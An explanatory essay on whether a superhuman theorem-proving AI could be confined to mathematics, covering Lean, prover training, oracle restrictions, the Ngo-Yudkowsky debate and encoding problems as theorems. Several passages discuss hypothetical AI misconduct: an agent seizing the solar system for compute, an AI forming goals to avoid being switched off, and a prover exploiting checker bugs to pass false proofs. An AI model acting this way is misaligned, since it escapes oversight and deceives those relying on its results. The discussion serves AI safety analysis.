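# Could a superhuman theorem-proving AI be confined to mathematics?

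## What a theorem-proving system is, and what bounding it would mean

A theorem-proving system, or prover, is a computer program that takes a mathematical statement and searches for a proof of it. Researchers have built provers for decades, and for most of that time they were weak compared with a good mathematician. Now that they are strong, it is worth asking whether a system that proves theorems better than any human could do only that, or whether the reasoning behind its proofs would also make it good at planning, persuasion, programming and much else. The answer matters for AI safety because a machine that could settle hard questions and do nothing more might offer a good part of the benefit of very capable AI with less of the danger.

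By the end of 2026, AI had helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that on 10 November a committee of five physicists had accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

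### Statements, proofs and proof checkers

A mathematical statement is a claim precise enough to be true or false, such as "there are infinitely many primes". An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof. A proof is a chain of steps that leads from the axioms, by fixed rules, to the statement. Proofs in journals leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Formal proofs are possible because, as the Lean project's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains, most if not all ordinary methods of proof reduce to a small set of axioms and rules.

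Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the formal language that comes up most often in this subject. Here is a complete theorem in it, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The top line names the theorem `swap` and introduces `p` and `q`, which stand for any two statements. It then introduces the assumption `h`, that `p` and `q` are both true (the sign ∧ means "and"). The claim, that `q` and `p` are both true, comes after the last colon, and the word `by` opens the proof. The next line applies `And.intro`, a rule of logic that proves "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B. That leaves two goals, first `q` and then `p`. The line `exact h.right` proves `q` with the right-hand half of the assumption, and `exact h.left` proves `p` with the left-hand half. If those two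 lines were reversed, Lean would report an error, because the left-hand half proves `p` where the goal is `q`.

The proof of this theorem would be the same whether `p` stood for a fact about triangles or for the claim that a certain processor never divides wrongly.

Commands such as `apply` and `exact` are instructions for building a proof. Lean's tutorial chapter *Tactics* distinguishes them from the finished object they produce. A proof checker, called the kernel in Lean, is the small program that accepts or rejects that object. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the AI models that write proofs as fuzzy and statistical, and the checker as literal to a fault. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so people can rely on a proof from a system they neither understand nor trust. Because checkers can have bugs,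 the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several, written in different programming languages, on the 17-million-line Riemann proof. They used an inert copy of the proof that malicious code in the original could not reach.

A checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept no proof of the faulty statement, but it still accepts the statement as well-formed. The mistake also occurs in subtler forms. Of some 290 OpenAI papers that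 came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem.

### How a prover learns

Most recent provers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training a model means adjusting those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next, usually in a very large body of general text and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions that its developers supply. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

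The hard part of RL is scoring. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times without a person judging the games. No such rules determine whether an essay is good, so developers have to pay people to judge it or train another model to imitate the judges, and both are fallible. Adam Marblestone, who is on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that mathematics is far more open-ended than Go, yet a computer can still check whether a proof is right.

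In a typical round of training on proofs, the model receives a formal statement and writes many candidate proofs. The checker accepts a few, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the steps in those proofs. The cycle then repeats with another statement. Nobody has to know a proof in advance. If every attempt at a statement fails, the model has no success to learn from, so designers also need easier statements that lead up to the hard ones.

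The score in this procedure depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof. It neither rewards nor penalises skills outside mathematics, so the training does not push a model to lose any knowledge of chemistry it started with.

### Three kinds of system

How much a prover knows besides mathematics depends largely on what its developers started from. Some build a prover that learns without imitating human proofs. One example is Peano, which Gabriel Poesia developed at Stanford. It tries combinations of actions from a finite set, looks for patterns in the ones that succeed, and turns those patterns into larger steps for later use. Poesia reported that it learned abstract rules of algebra this way without being taught them explicitly. But such a system has to reinvent much of what people already know and may get stuck on the way, according to the Asterisk essay.

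Other developers start with a pretrained language model and train it further on proofs. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof this way in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025 on top of its general model DeepSeek-V3. Provers of this kind and those trained from scratch both count as specialised, because their makers want little from them besides proofs. But a specialised prover built on a general language model may retain much of what that model learned from ordinary text.

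A general reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length on many kinds of task, including mathematics. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and Claude is a current one.

These origins change what confinement would require. Whether a system like Peano can gain any wider skill from practice at proof alone is an open question. A prover built on a language model may have wider skills before it attempts its first proof, so anyone who doesn't want it to have them would need to remove them. Developers of a general reasoning model build those skills in deliberately.

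### Five places for a boundary

Bounding a system can mean limiting the questions it accepts, the answers it releases, its training data, the skills it has after training, or the aims it pursues. People who call a system "confined to mathematics" may mean any of these, and limiting one often leaves the others unrestricted.

An operator who puts a model behind an interface that accepts only formal statements in Lean limits the form of the questions but hardly limits their subject. According to the Lean tutorial, there is no sharp line between verifying a piece of mathematics and verifying that a chip, a program or a network protocol meets its specification, because once someone has described the thing in mathematical terms, its correctness is a theorem. Amazon Web Services already uses Lean to prove security properties of the access policies in its permissions system, Cedar. If the model behind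 the interface is a general one, the interface also leaves its skills as broad as before.

Limits on answers have a longer history in AI safety, under the name "oracle". In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish two uses of the word. It can mean a superintelligent system that only answers questions, or a component that a larger system consults on a single subject. They list restricting answers to "yes" or "no" among the precautions that researchers have proposed for the superintelligent kind. A provability oracle, a hypothetical system that reports only whether a statement has a proof that the checker accepts, would apply this restriction to mathematics.

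But even a one-word answer can have effects well outside mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The hypothesis has implications for fields from computational biology to database management, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the model had released only the verdict, people in those fields would have had no method to work from, but would still have learned that an assumed limit on their algorithms might not hold.

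Developers can also set the limit earlier, in the training data. Data filtering means leaving chosen subjects out of the data so that the model never learns them. At the extreme, a prover could be trained only on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. All of its data would be mathematics, but Lean is also a programming language, and a model that learned to write it fluently might learn something about programming in general. Developers would have to test whether it did, because filtering alone does not guarantee that it wouldn't.

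A boundary on skills applies to the trained model, regardless of what it was trained on. One way to impose it is unlearning, which changes a model after training so that it loses a chosen skill or body of knowledge. Even if unlearning worked perfectly and left a model that could only prove theorems, somebody could still connect it to a system with broader abilities, and the model would have no control over the questions it received. Sarma and Hay consider this case for mathematical components in general. They argue that flaws in a narrow component are not inherently risky while people use it only in its own field, but that the same flaws could be dangerous inside a larger and more general system, which might exploit them to manipulate its user.

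Aims are the outcomes a system works towards, whether or not anyone asked for them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent given the task of proving the Riemann Hypothesis. In Understanding AI's retelling, the agent converts the solar system into computing hardware to get as much computing power as possible for the problem. The question is pure mathematics and the answer could be a single word, but there is no limit on what the agent will do to get it. It is just as conceivable that a general reasoning model, able to do a great many things, would prove the theorem and then stop.

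### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about confining a prover is about three questions. The first is encoding, or which problems from other fields someone can rewrite as a mathematical statement whose proof yields the answer. The more problems can be encoded, the less a rule of accepting only mathematical questions restricts what the prover can be used for. The second is transfer, or how much training on proofs changes a model's performance on other kinds of tasks. This affects whether training on filtered data would produce a model with narrow skills. The third is whether the system comes to pursue aims outside its task.

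The start-up Harmonic shows how the first two get mixed up, because its plans rely on both. According to the Asterisk essay, the company raised $75 million on the prospect of transfer, that AI developed first on mathematics will reason better and invent fewer falsehoods in other domains. Harmonic also talks about verifying software and about applications in factories, which depend on encoding, or how much of a factory can be described formally. Marblestone thinks the extent of transfer is an open question and finds the factory applications less clear than the software ones.

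Answering one of the three questions leaves the other two mostly open. If every practical problem could be encoded as a mathematical one, a prover with no other skill would still be a powerful tool for biology or for breaking into computers, for anyone able to write the encodings. If skill at proof transferred completely to other domains, the system would be generally capable, and we would still need to find out what it did with its abilities when nobody had asked it for a theorem.

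## The argument over whether skill at proof can stand alone

Researchers were arguing about transfer and aims years before any prover was strong enough to test either. On 5 September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a long argument on the chat service Discord. The transcript covers much besides mathematics, but Ngo began with theorem-proving because he thought it a clearer case than science in general. Yudkowsky later asked people not to describe anything in the transcript as his main argument, because he had picked his replies to suit Ngo's questions.

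Yudkowsky thought that within about two years of the first dangerously capable AI, so many groups would have the technology that one of them would destroy the world with it, unless an early developer used its own system to prevent this. Ngo was less sure. He thought developers might build systems that understood the world far better than people do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

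### Ngo's imagined prover

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a prover in which a setter, which poses problems, is trained against a solver, which tries to prove them. Ngo's intuition was that such a system could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. As partial evidence, he pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. He said he would have been much less optimistic if researchers had been able to get models to reason only by first training them to act in complex environments.

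He was imagining a system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do, but perhaps understood only mathematics, or mathematics and some other sciences. Yudkowsky's most favourable remarks about provers concerned a different sort of machine.

Ngo also gave a reason to expect that an AI could have some skills without others. He thought mathematics seemed much closer to pattern recognition than running a company does. A chief executive has to stay coherent over long periods, remember what happened months ago, be motivated and keep track of their own thinking. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might reason very well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory.

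Yudkowsky doubted that skills stop so neatly at the limits of the training. He recalled that researchers had trained the language model Transformer-XL to attend to about 380 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and found that it still worked at about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. Yudkowsky said that after seeing one tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by another, while Ngo said that a second would surprise him slightly.

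### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky explained his general view with an analogy. Suppose a developer wants a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Leaving blue cars out of the training won't achieve this, because what the system learns about steering a red car will be almost exactly what it needs to steer a blue one. The developer might manage to build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

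The analogy only helps if proving theorems and, say, manipulating people have nearly as much in common as driving two different cars. Yudkowsky thought they have more in common than people realise, and he described the shared part as a kind of search. The system considers a possible input, predicts its result, scores that result, and looks for inputs whose results score highly. When a prover works in Lean, the input might be a command such as `apply And.intro`, the result is the list of goals that remain, and the score estimates how close the proof is to completion. When a planner tries to win an election, the input is an action, the result is its predicted consequences, and the score is how much they help the candidate.

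Set out this way, the two tasks have the same structure, but they differ greatly in the middle step, predicting what an action will do. The rules that determine which goals remain after a Lean command are short and exact. Predicting how voters will react to a speech takes a great deal of knowledge about people, and a system could be excellent at searching and have none of that knowledge.

Yudkowsky also disputed that mathematics is mostly a matter of recognising patterns. He said human mathematics is very much about goals, because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Someone looking for the proof has to see that this smaller fact would help, prove it, and return to the original problem. Planning also involves, in large part, choosing intermediate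 aims because they serve later ones and dropping them when they don't.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they developed for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other people. He said that if Ngo knew how people do this, Ngo would find it more plausible that a system trained on theorems would generalise to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans. Three days later, commenting on Ngo's summary of the conversation, Yudkowsky qualified this. He said the connection between handaxes and taking over the world holds "by default", for something that has learned to chip handaxes in a very general way. Developers might be able to avert the default, but that would take work, and he expected easier methods to destroy the world before they had done it.

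Yudkowsky did not explain the common machinery in detail, saying he had tried before, with other people too, without much luck. He argued that somebody who doesn't know what two abilities share will predictably underestimate how much they share. Ngo replied that there is also an opposite bias, which is to lump different human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be much more inclined to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

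Both biases are plausible, but we don't know how large they are, so we can't use them to tell whether proof and planning are more like two cars or more like sight and hearing. To settle that, we would need either an account of the mechanisms or tests on trained systems.

Yudkowsky cited one piece of evidence from AI, which was GPT-3. In an earlier debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each of many domains. Yudkowsky had replied that people can design cars even though the human brain has regions only for tasks such as vision and controlling movement, and none for designing cars. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. This is good evidence against Hanson's position as Yudkowsky described it, but weaker evidence about provers. GPT-3 learned from text on a huge range of subjects, and the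 same kind of model might pick up far fewer skills from proofs.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky was much less pessimistic about provers than the car analogy would suggest. He asked Ngo to suppose that a proof of the ABC Conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, would immediately save the world. In that case, he said, a plausible way to survive would be to try to build a shallow mind that had memorised a vast number of fairly simple patterns in proofs by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its large store of patterns and deep search might be enough. He wasn't sure that this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

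He returned to the idea when Ngo compared mathematics with pattern recognition. A mathematician of this kind would still need something to direct its search, and he suggested an outer framework like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. That framework might be powerful enough without being reflective (reasoning about itself). He concluded that it would plausibly be much easier to build a system that was superhuman at formal proof but not "agentic", the two men's word for tending to pursue goals in the world.

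This division of labour might be safer because the neural network only estimates which steps look promising. The part that pursues a goal is an ordinary program that engineers wrote and can read, and it works towards whatever statement they give it and then stops. Without this division, the pursuit of subgoals would take place somewhere among the network's adjustable numbers, where nobody can easily inspect it. Yudkowsky cautioned, however, that separating out the search is not a general recipe for safety.

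He also expected the successors of current methods to generalise to taking over the world if they could learn to do almost any task at a sufficiently superhuman level. He thought the level required would depend on the task, and would plausibly be higher for theorem-proving. Tasks that make money, and all the tasks he could think of that might save the world, seemed to him much more dangerous. He stressed that much of his concern was about what developers would build first, not what is possible in principle.

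Part of the reason Yudkowsky treated mathematics as a milder case became clear when the conversation turned to science. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also needs a model of the real world to form hypotheses about it. Designing an experiment takes planning, because the scientist has to arrange equipment so that the outcome will distinguish one hypothesis from another. Pure mathematics seems to require none of this. But Yudkowsky added that people also infer hidden causes from what they observe when they do mathematics, and that this may be inseparable from mathematics. If so, he said, the conclusion would be "Whoops I guess you get science from math after all".

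After these concessions, the two men disagreed about less than they had seemed to at first. Both thought a superhuman prover without aims of its own might be possible, but Yudkowsky's version worked by memory and search, and Ngo's by deep understanding. Whether memory and search are enough to surpass the best human mathematicians is a question about mathematics as much as about AI. If a prover needs deeper understanding at some point, the dispute about red and blue cars returns in full, because Yudkowsky would expect that understanding to apply beyond mathematics. He thought a system at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein.

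He also said that if bare proofs could somehow be used to prevent a catastrophe, he would drop other lines of research to pursue that one. He was not as open to Ngo's preferred use for a limited AI, which was AI safety research. In Shah and Yudkowsky, a November 2021 discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, he said that a system able to do such research would be dangerous however narrowly it operated, because the work itself was so powerful. He said that asking for a safely weak system to do that work was like asking for "nonwet water".

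### Chess, Go and protein folding

Ngo set out the positive case for his view later that September, in notes that several people commented on, beginning with the history of AI. People once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, and then an algorithm that is essentially useless for real-world tasks beat the best players. Go required more flexible methods of learning, but the resulting systems were still nowhere near able to do anything else. He thought the same was true of the video games StarCraft and Dota, and of protein folding (predicting the shape of a protein). He expected the pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

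The record is a good reason to distrust anyone's intuition, including Yudkowsky's, about which tasks require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that mathematics, like chess, can be mastered without it. A chess program works with a fixed set of 64 squares and six kinds of piece, whereas mathematicians regularly invent new kinds of object to solve problems about old ones. It is not obvious whether the ability to do that well would be useful outside mathematics.

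Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less comfortable with an AI designing molecular machines, which he called a different order of problem. Events have supported him on the proof, which Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. But Claude is a general reasoning model, so its success doesn't add to Ngo's list of narrow systems that beat humans at a single thing. It also isn't evidence against the idea that a narrow system could do equally well.

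Ngo also argued from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He doubted the common view that our ancestors acquired a core of general intelligence that turned out to be useful for everything, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species separated fairly recently. He proposed that chimpanzees already have a good deal of general intelligence, but that evolution never directed it toward the skills people value, partly because chimpanzees had no accumulating culture to learn from. If he is right, general intelligence isn't much use for a skill until it has been directed toward that skill, and an AI trained only to prove theorems could remain poor at everything else.

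Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, doubted that this carries over from chimpanzees to AI. She found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Her objection is serious for a system that learns to predict events in general, but weaker for a prover, which may not have to predict anything about the world.

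Ngo also rejected Yudkowsky's sharp distinction between memorising patterns and understanding. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start grasping them at a higher level and inferring some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually develops a model of the world. The same reasoning suggests that a system whose patterns all came from mathematics would develop a model of mathematics, and might get very deep into it without learning that people exist. Yudkowsky agreed that one could hold this view of patterns, but said it didn't follow that models built like GPT-3 could keep going deeper until they matched human understanding.

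Shah, too, expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. The pace of change affects what developers could do about a prover that was starting to acquire wider skills. If the skills came gradually, regular tests outside mathematics would probably detect them while they were still weak, but if they came abruptly, the prover could show no sign of them in those tests until shortly before it became dangerous.

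### What evolution selected for

The handaxe argument relies on the example of human mathematicians, and one reader of the published transcript asked whether we could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected our ancestors for proving theorems, so the human brain has no region that specialises in it. A species like that can only do mathematics with abilities it already has for other purposes.

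The objection is easiest to assess by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that anything very good at proof needs general reasoning. The second is that machinery useful only for mathematics would be enough, if something were to build it. We would expect human mathematicians to reuse their reasoning about tools and people under either hypothesis, because even if specialised machinery would be enough, evolution had no reason to build it. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses in proportion to how much more likely it is under one than under the other. This reuse is nearly certain under both, so observing it hardly changes the odds.

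The reader granted that the human case is some evidence, because it shows that at least one design that can prove theorems can also reason about people. Brains shaped by life on the savannah can also do research mathematics, which suggests that the general abilities include most of what proof requires. But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the reverse claim, that skill at proof includes the general abilities, and that doesn't follow.

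Ngo raised two differences between people and neural networks that also weaken the analogy, and Yudkowsky accepted both. The genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn most of what it knows about the world afresh. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck, and thought that without it individual humans would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. People also evolved in surroundings where they had to run around surviving all day, and were not selected for solving mathematical problems. A prover's training need not involve either of these pressures towards general ability.

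### Practice and ability in people

If proof draws on the same machinery as other reasoning, practising mathematics might make people better at reasoning about other things, which would be more direct evidence. Psychologists have looked for this effect for more than a century, largely because schools have long justified teaching mathematics, and before that Latin, as training for the mind.

The classic experiments are in Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they were considerably faster, and took tests before and after on similar tasks they had not practised. Thorndike and Woodworth used "function" to mean almost any mental skill, including multiplication, chess playing and reasoning, although the tasks they trained were much simpler. From six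 subjects, they concluded that getting better at one function need not improve similar ones and may even harm them, and that practice carries over only where the two functions have identical elements.

An experiment in which six people marked letters is limited evidence about research mathematics, but the idea of identical elements is useful here. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because a red car and a blue car share almost all their elements, and Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected practice with one to carry over to the other. They found that tasks can look alike but share little of what practice improves, which is a reason not to judge from appearances whether practice will carry over.

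The best evidence for transfer from mathematics concerns reasoning that is already close to proof. Psychologists often study this reasoning with a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020) cites an earlier finding that mathematics undergraduates and other students differed clearly on this puzzle. This comparison can't separate the effect of studying mathematics from the possibility that good reasoners are more likely to choose it.

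Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, addressed part of this problem by following students over time. They compared students who chose to continue mathematics after it stopped being compulsory with those who chose English literature. The mathematics students' reasoning about "if … then" statements developed more, although nobody had taught them the logic of such statements.

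Attridge and Inglis found that the mathematics students moved towards what psychologists call the defective reading of if-then statements, not towards the textbook one. On the defective reading, a card with a consonant is irrelevant to the rule "if a card has a vowel, it has an even number". In standard logic, the rule counts as true of that card, whatever its number. Mathematics seems to have changed how the students reasoned, but the change was specific, and it concerned a form of statement that appears throughout mathematics textbooks. Since the students had chosen their own subjects, some other difference between the groups could also have contributed.

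Evidence is weaker still for far transfer, meaning transfer to tasks that have little in common with the one practised. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, enough to put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the pupils without lessons. It was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. But few of the studies gave the comparison group some other new activity, so the gains could have come from the novelty and attention. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the same two psychologists reviewed training in chess, music and working memory, and found that better-designed experiments tended to show smaller effects.

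Yet people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from intelligence tests at 11 to national examinations at 16. A single measure of general intelligence from the earlier tests accounted for about 59% of the variation in mathematics results, 48% in English, and 18% in art and design. It predicted success to some degree in all 25 subjects.

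These two sets of findings are compatible, because two abilities can be correlated without either causing the other. Whatever makes some children quick to learn may help them with both algebra and essays, even though an extra year of algebra does little for their essays.

The relevant finding depends on how developers built the prover. A prover that starts as a pretrained language model resembles a student who already has broad abilities and then practises one subject. The studies of practice are the closer comparison for such a prover, and they suggest that training on proofs might add little to its other skills.

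A prover trained from scratch is different because its training has to build a mind rather than exercise an existing one, which makes the process closer to evolution than to school. Yudkowsky argues that, among all the networks such training could plausibly find, those that are extremely good at proof will also contain most of the machinery for other tasks. The strong correlation between abilities in people may not carry over to these networks, because human brains all have much the same design. Strong chess players, for example, tend to be somewhat more intelligent than average, but among chess programs, playing strength has no connection with the ability to write an essay or plan a holiday.

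### Whether aims could extend beyond mathematics

The two men disagreed about more than skills. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a system able to drive a blue car might never do so. He worried that the ability would be there if the system's reasoning ever turned to blue cars, and wrote that "if blue cars are fire, you sure are playing with that fire".

Ngo thought that people want power mainly because wanting it resembles things our ancestors evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. An AI with no such history could then be very intelligent without wanting power. Yudkowsky objected that this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Power is also useful for almost any purpose, so an intelligent agent that wants anything at all may conclude that it should acquire some. Bostrom's agent, which takes over the solar system to evaluate the Riemann Hypothesis, reasons this way.

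Yudkowsky also argued that training a system hard for one thing tends to make it want something else that accompanied that thing during training. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want food, sex, status and so on. Similarly, a prover rewarded for accepted proofs might come to aim at something that usually accompanied them. But if it had only encountered formal mathematics, that aim would most likely be mathematical too, such as a shorter list of goals left to prove.

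In a separate discussion on an AI safety forum, one participant claimed that an AI trained only in a limited domain such as mathematics could still have goals outside it. The participant argued that if people discovered they were living in a computer simulation, they would quickly form goals about the world outside, starting with making sure nobody switched the simulation off. On this view, chess programs lack such goals only because they are too stupid.

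Another participant replied that intelligence is irrelevant. He argued that training that rewards only good chess will not produce a system that thinks about anything beyond the board, however large the system is, because every such thought uses computation that could have gone into the next move. Training therefore discourages these thoughts from the start, long before they could become elaborate enough to interfere with it. Even if computation were so plentiful that they did not weaken play, nothing would reward them, and they could arise only by chance or as a side effect of thinking about chess. He thought the same of mathematics in general, except for mathematics that comes from real-world data or in which the AI studies itself.

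The reply seems right to me about the simulation example. People who learned they were in a simulation would already want to stay alive and would know what being switched off means, whereas a prover that had seen only theorems would have neither that wish nor that knowledge.

The argument that skill at proof can stand alone is weaker when it comes to proof checkers, which can have bugs. If a prover stumbled on a string of symbols that made the checker accept a false proof, training would make it more likely to use that trick again. The prover could learn the trick without any idea of what a computer is, so this wouldn't amount to an aim in the outside world. But training would have rewarded behaviour that reached beyond mathematics.

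The reply also assumes that the prover is trained only on mathematics. A prover built on a pretrained language model is trained on text about computers, people, AI companies and the possibility of being switched off before any training on proofs. Pretraining also rewards it for modelling what people think and want, so thoughts about the outside world would not have to arise by chance. Training on proofs might leave all of this unused, but the argument from chess does not show that it would.

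## What can be written as a theorem

How useful a prover could be outside mathematics, even if it had learned nothing else, depends on which problems people can encode as theorems.

### Factoring a number

Take the statement that there are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, with ab = 8051. In Lean, the statement and a proof of it fit on two lines:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, a > 1 ∧ b > 1 ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
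  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there exist", and `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers. The second line supplies 83 for a and 97 for b, and `by decide` makes Lean check by calculation that both exceed 1 and that their product is 8051. Logicians call this a constructive proof because it shows that something exists by producing it. Anyone who wants to factor 8051 can copy the answer from the proof.

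Another proof of the same statement doesn't use 83 or 97. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat observed that if p is an odd prime, then 2 to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. About twenty multiplications show that 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves a remainder of 2274 on division by 8051. So 8051 is not prime and must be the product of two smaller whole numbers above 1, but the proof doesn't show what they are.

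The difference hardly matters for a number as small as 8051, since anyone can find the factors by trying small primes in turn. But the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on it. A typical RSA public key contains a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A laptop can show almost at once that the number is not prime, but finding the two primes is far harder.

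Even if a prover reports only that a statement has a proof, a user who can ask several questions can recover the factors using pure arithmetic. The user can ask whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 45, then keep halving the range that remains. The smaller factor of 8051 can be at most 89, so seven questions are enough. The 617-digit key would take about 1,024 questions, provided that the prover could settle them.

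### Planning for a robot

A plan of action is less obviously mathematical than a number, but Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, made plans for a robot by proving theorems with a program called QA3. The robot, at the Stanford Research Institute, was a wheeled cart with a television camera and no arms, so it could only move things by pushing them.

Green used the situation calculus, a way of describing change in logic. Each fact carries a label for the situation in which it holds, so At(b, s) means that a certain box is at place b in situation s. An action turns one situation into another, and push(b, c, s) stands for the situation that results from pushing the box from b to c in situation s. Here is one of his examples in slightly simpler notation:

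```
1.  At(b, s₀)
2.  For every s, if At(b, s) then At(c, push(b, c, s))
3.  For every s, if At(c, s) then At(d, push(c, d, s))

To prove:  there is an s such that At(d, s)
```

The first premise is that the box is at b in the starting situation, s₀. The other two describe what pushing does. The theorem is that some situation exists in which the box is at d.

QA3 proved this by contradiction. It assumed that the box is never at d and derived consequences until one of them contradicted a premise. At each step it also updated a record of the situation that would count as an answer:

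| Premise used | What follows from the assumption | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | the box is never at d | s |
| 3 | the box is never at c | push(c, d, s) |
| 2 | the box is never at b | push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) |
| 1 | contradiction, since the box starts at b | push(c, d, push(b, c, s₀)) |

The last entry, read from the inside out, is a plan for the robot to push the box from b to c and then from c to d.

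Some proofs in the situation calculus yield no usable plan, just as Fermat's observation yields no factors. Green described a machine that starts at a and takes an action that leads to either b or c, though nobody knows which. The goal is d, which the machine can reach from b by one action and from c by another. QA3 could prove that d was reachable, but its answer gave two plans and no way to tell which to follow. Green had to add premises describing a test of where the machine was. QA3 could then produce a plan of the form "if at b, do this, otherwise do that".

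The choice of premises could also decide whether QA3 found a proof. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Several people wrote premises for the puzzle, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a good set of 13 premises, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, keeping only 25 of the 98 intermediate statements it generated. A person had used their insight into the puzzle to write those premises before QA3 started.

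### Any computation as a statement about numbers

Green needed a separate set of premises for each kind of problem. Logicians have a general method that covers everything a computer can do. The method depends on encoding a whole computation as one number.

One simple procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 3, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. If we write each of these with two digits and run them together, we get 0310051608040201. So saying that the procedure leads from 3 to 1 amounts to saying that there is a number whose pairs of digits begin with 03, end with 01 and follow the rule at every step. With some ingenuity, one can express this using only addition, multiplication and the vocabulary of logic. The same method works for any computer program, with the entire contents of the machine's memory in place of each pair of digits. So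 for every program and input, there is a statement of arithmetic that is true exactly when the program eventually halts on that input, and another program can write that statement down.

An even simpler kind of statement is enough. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. A set of natural numbers is Diophantine if some Diophantine equation with a parameter n has a solution exactly when n is in the set. For example, the set of composite numbers is Diophantine because n is composite exactly when n = (x + 2)(y + 2) has a solution in natural numbers. For n = 8051, a solution is x = 81 and y = 95.

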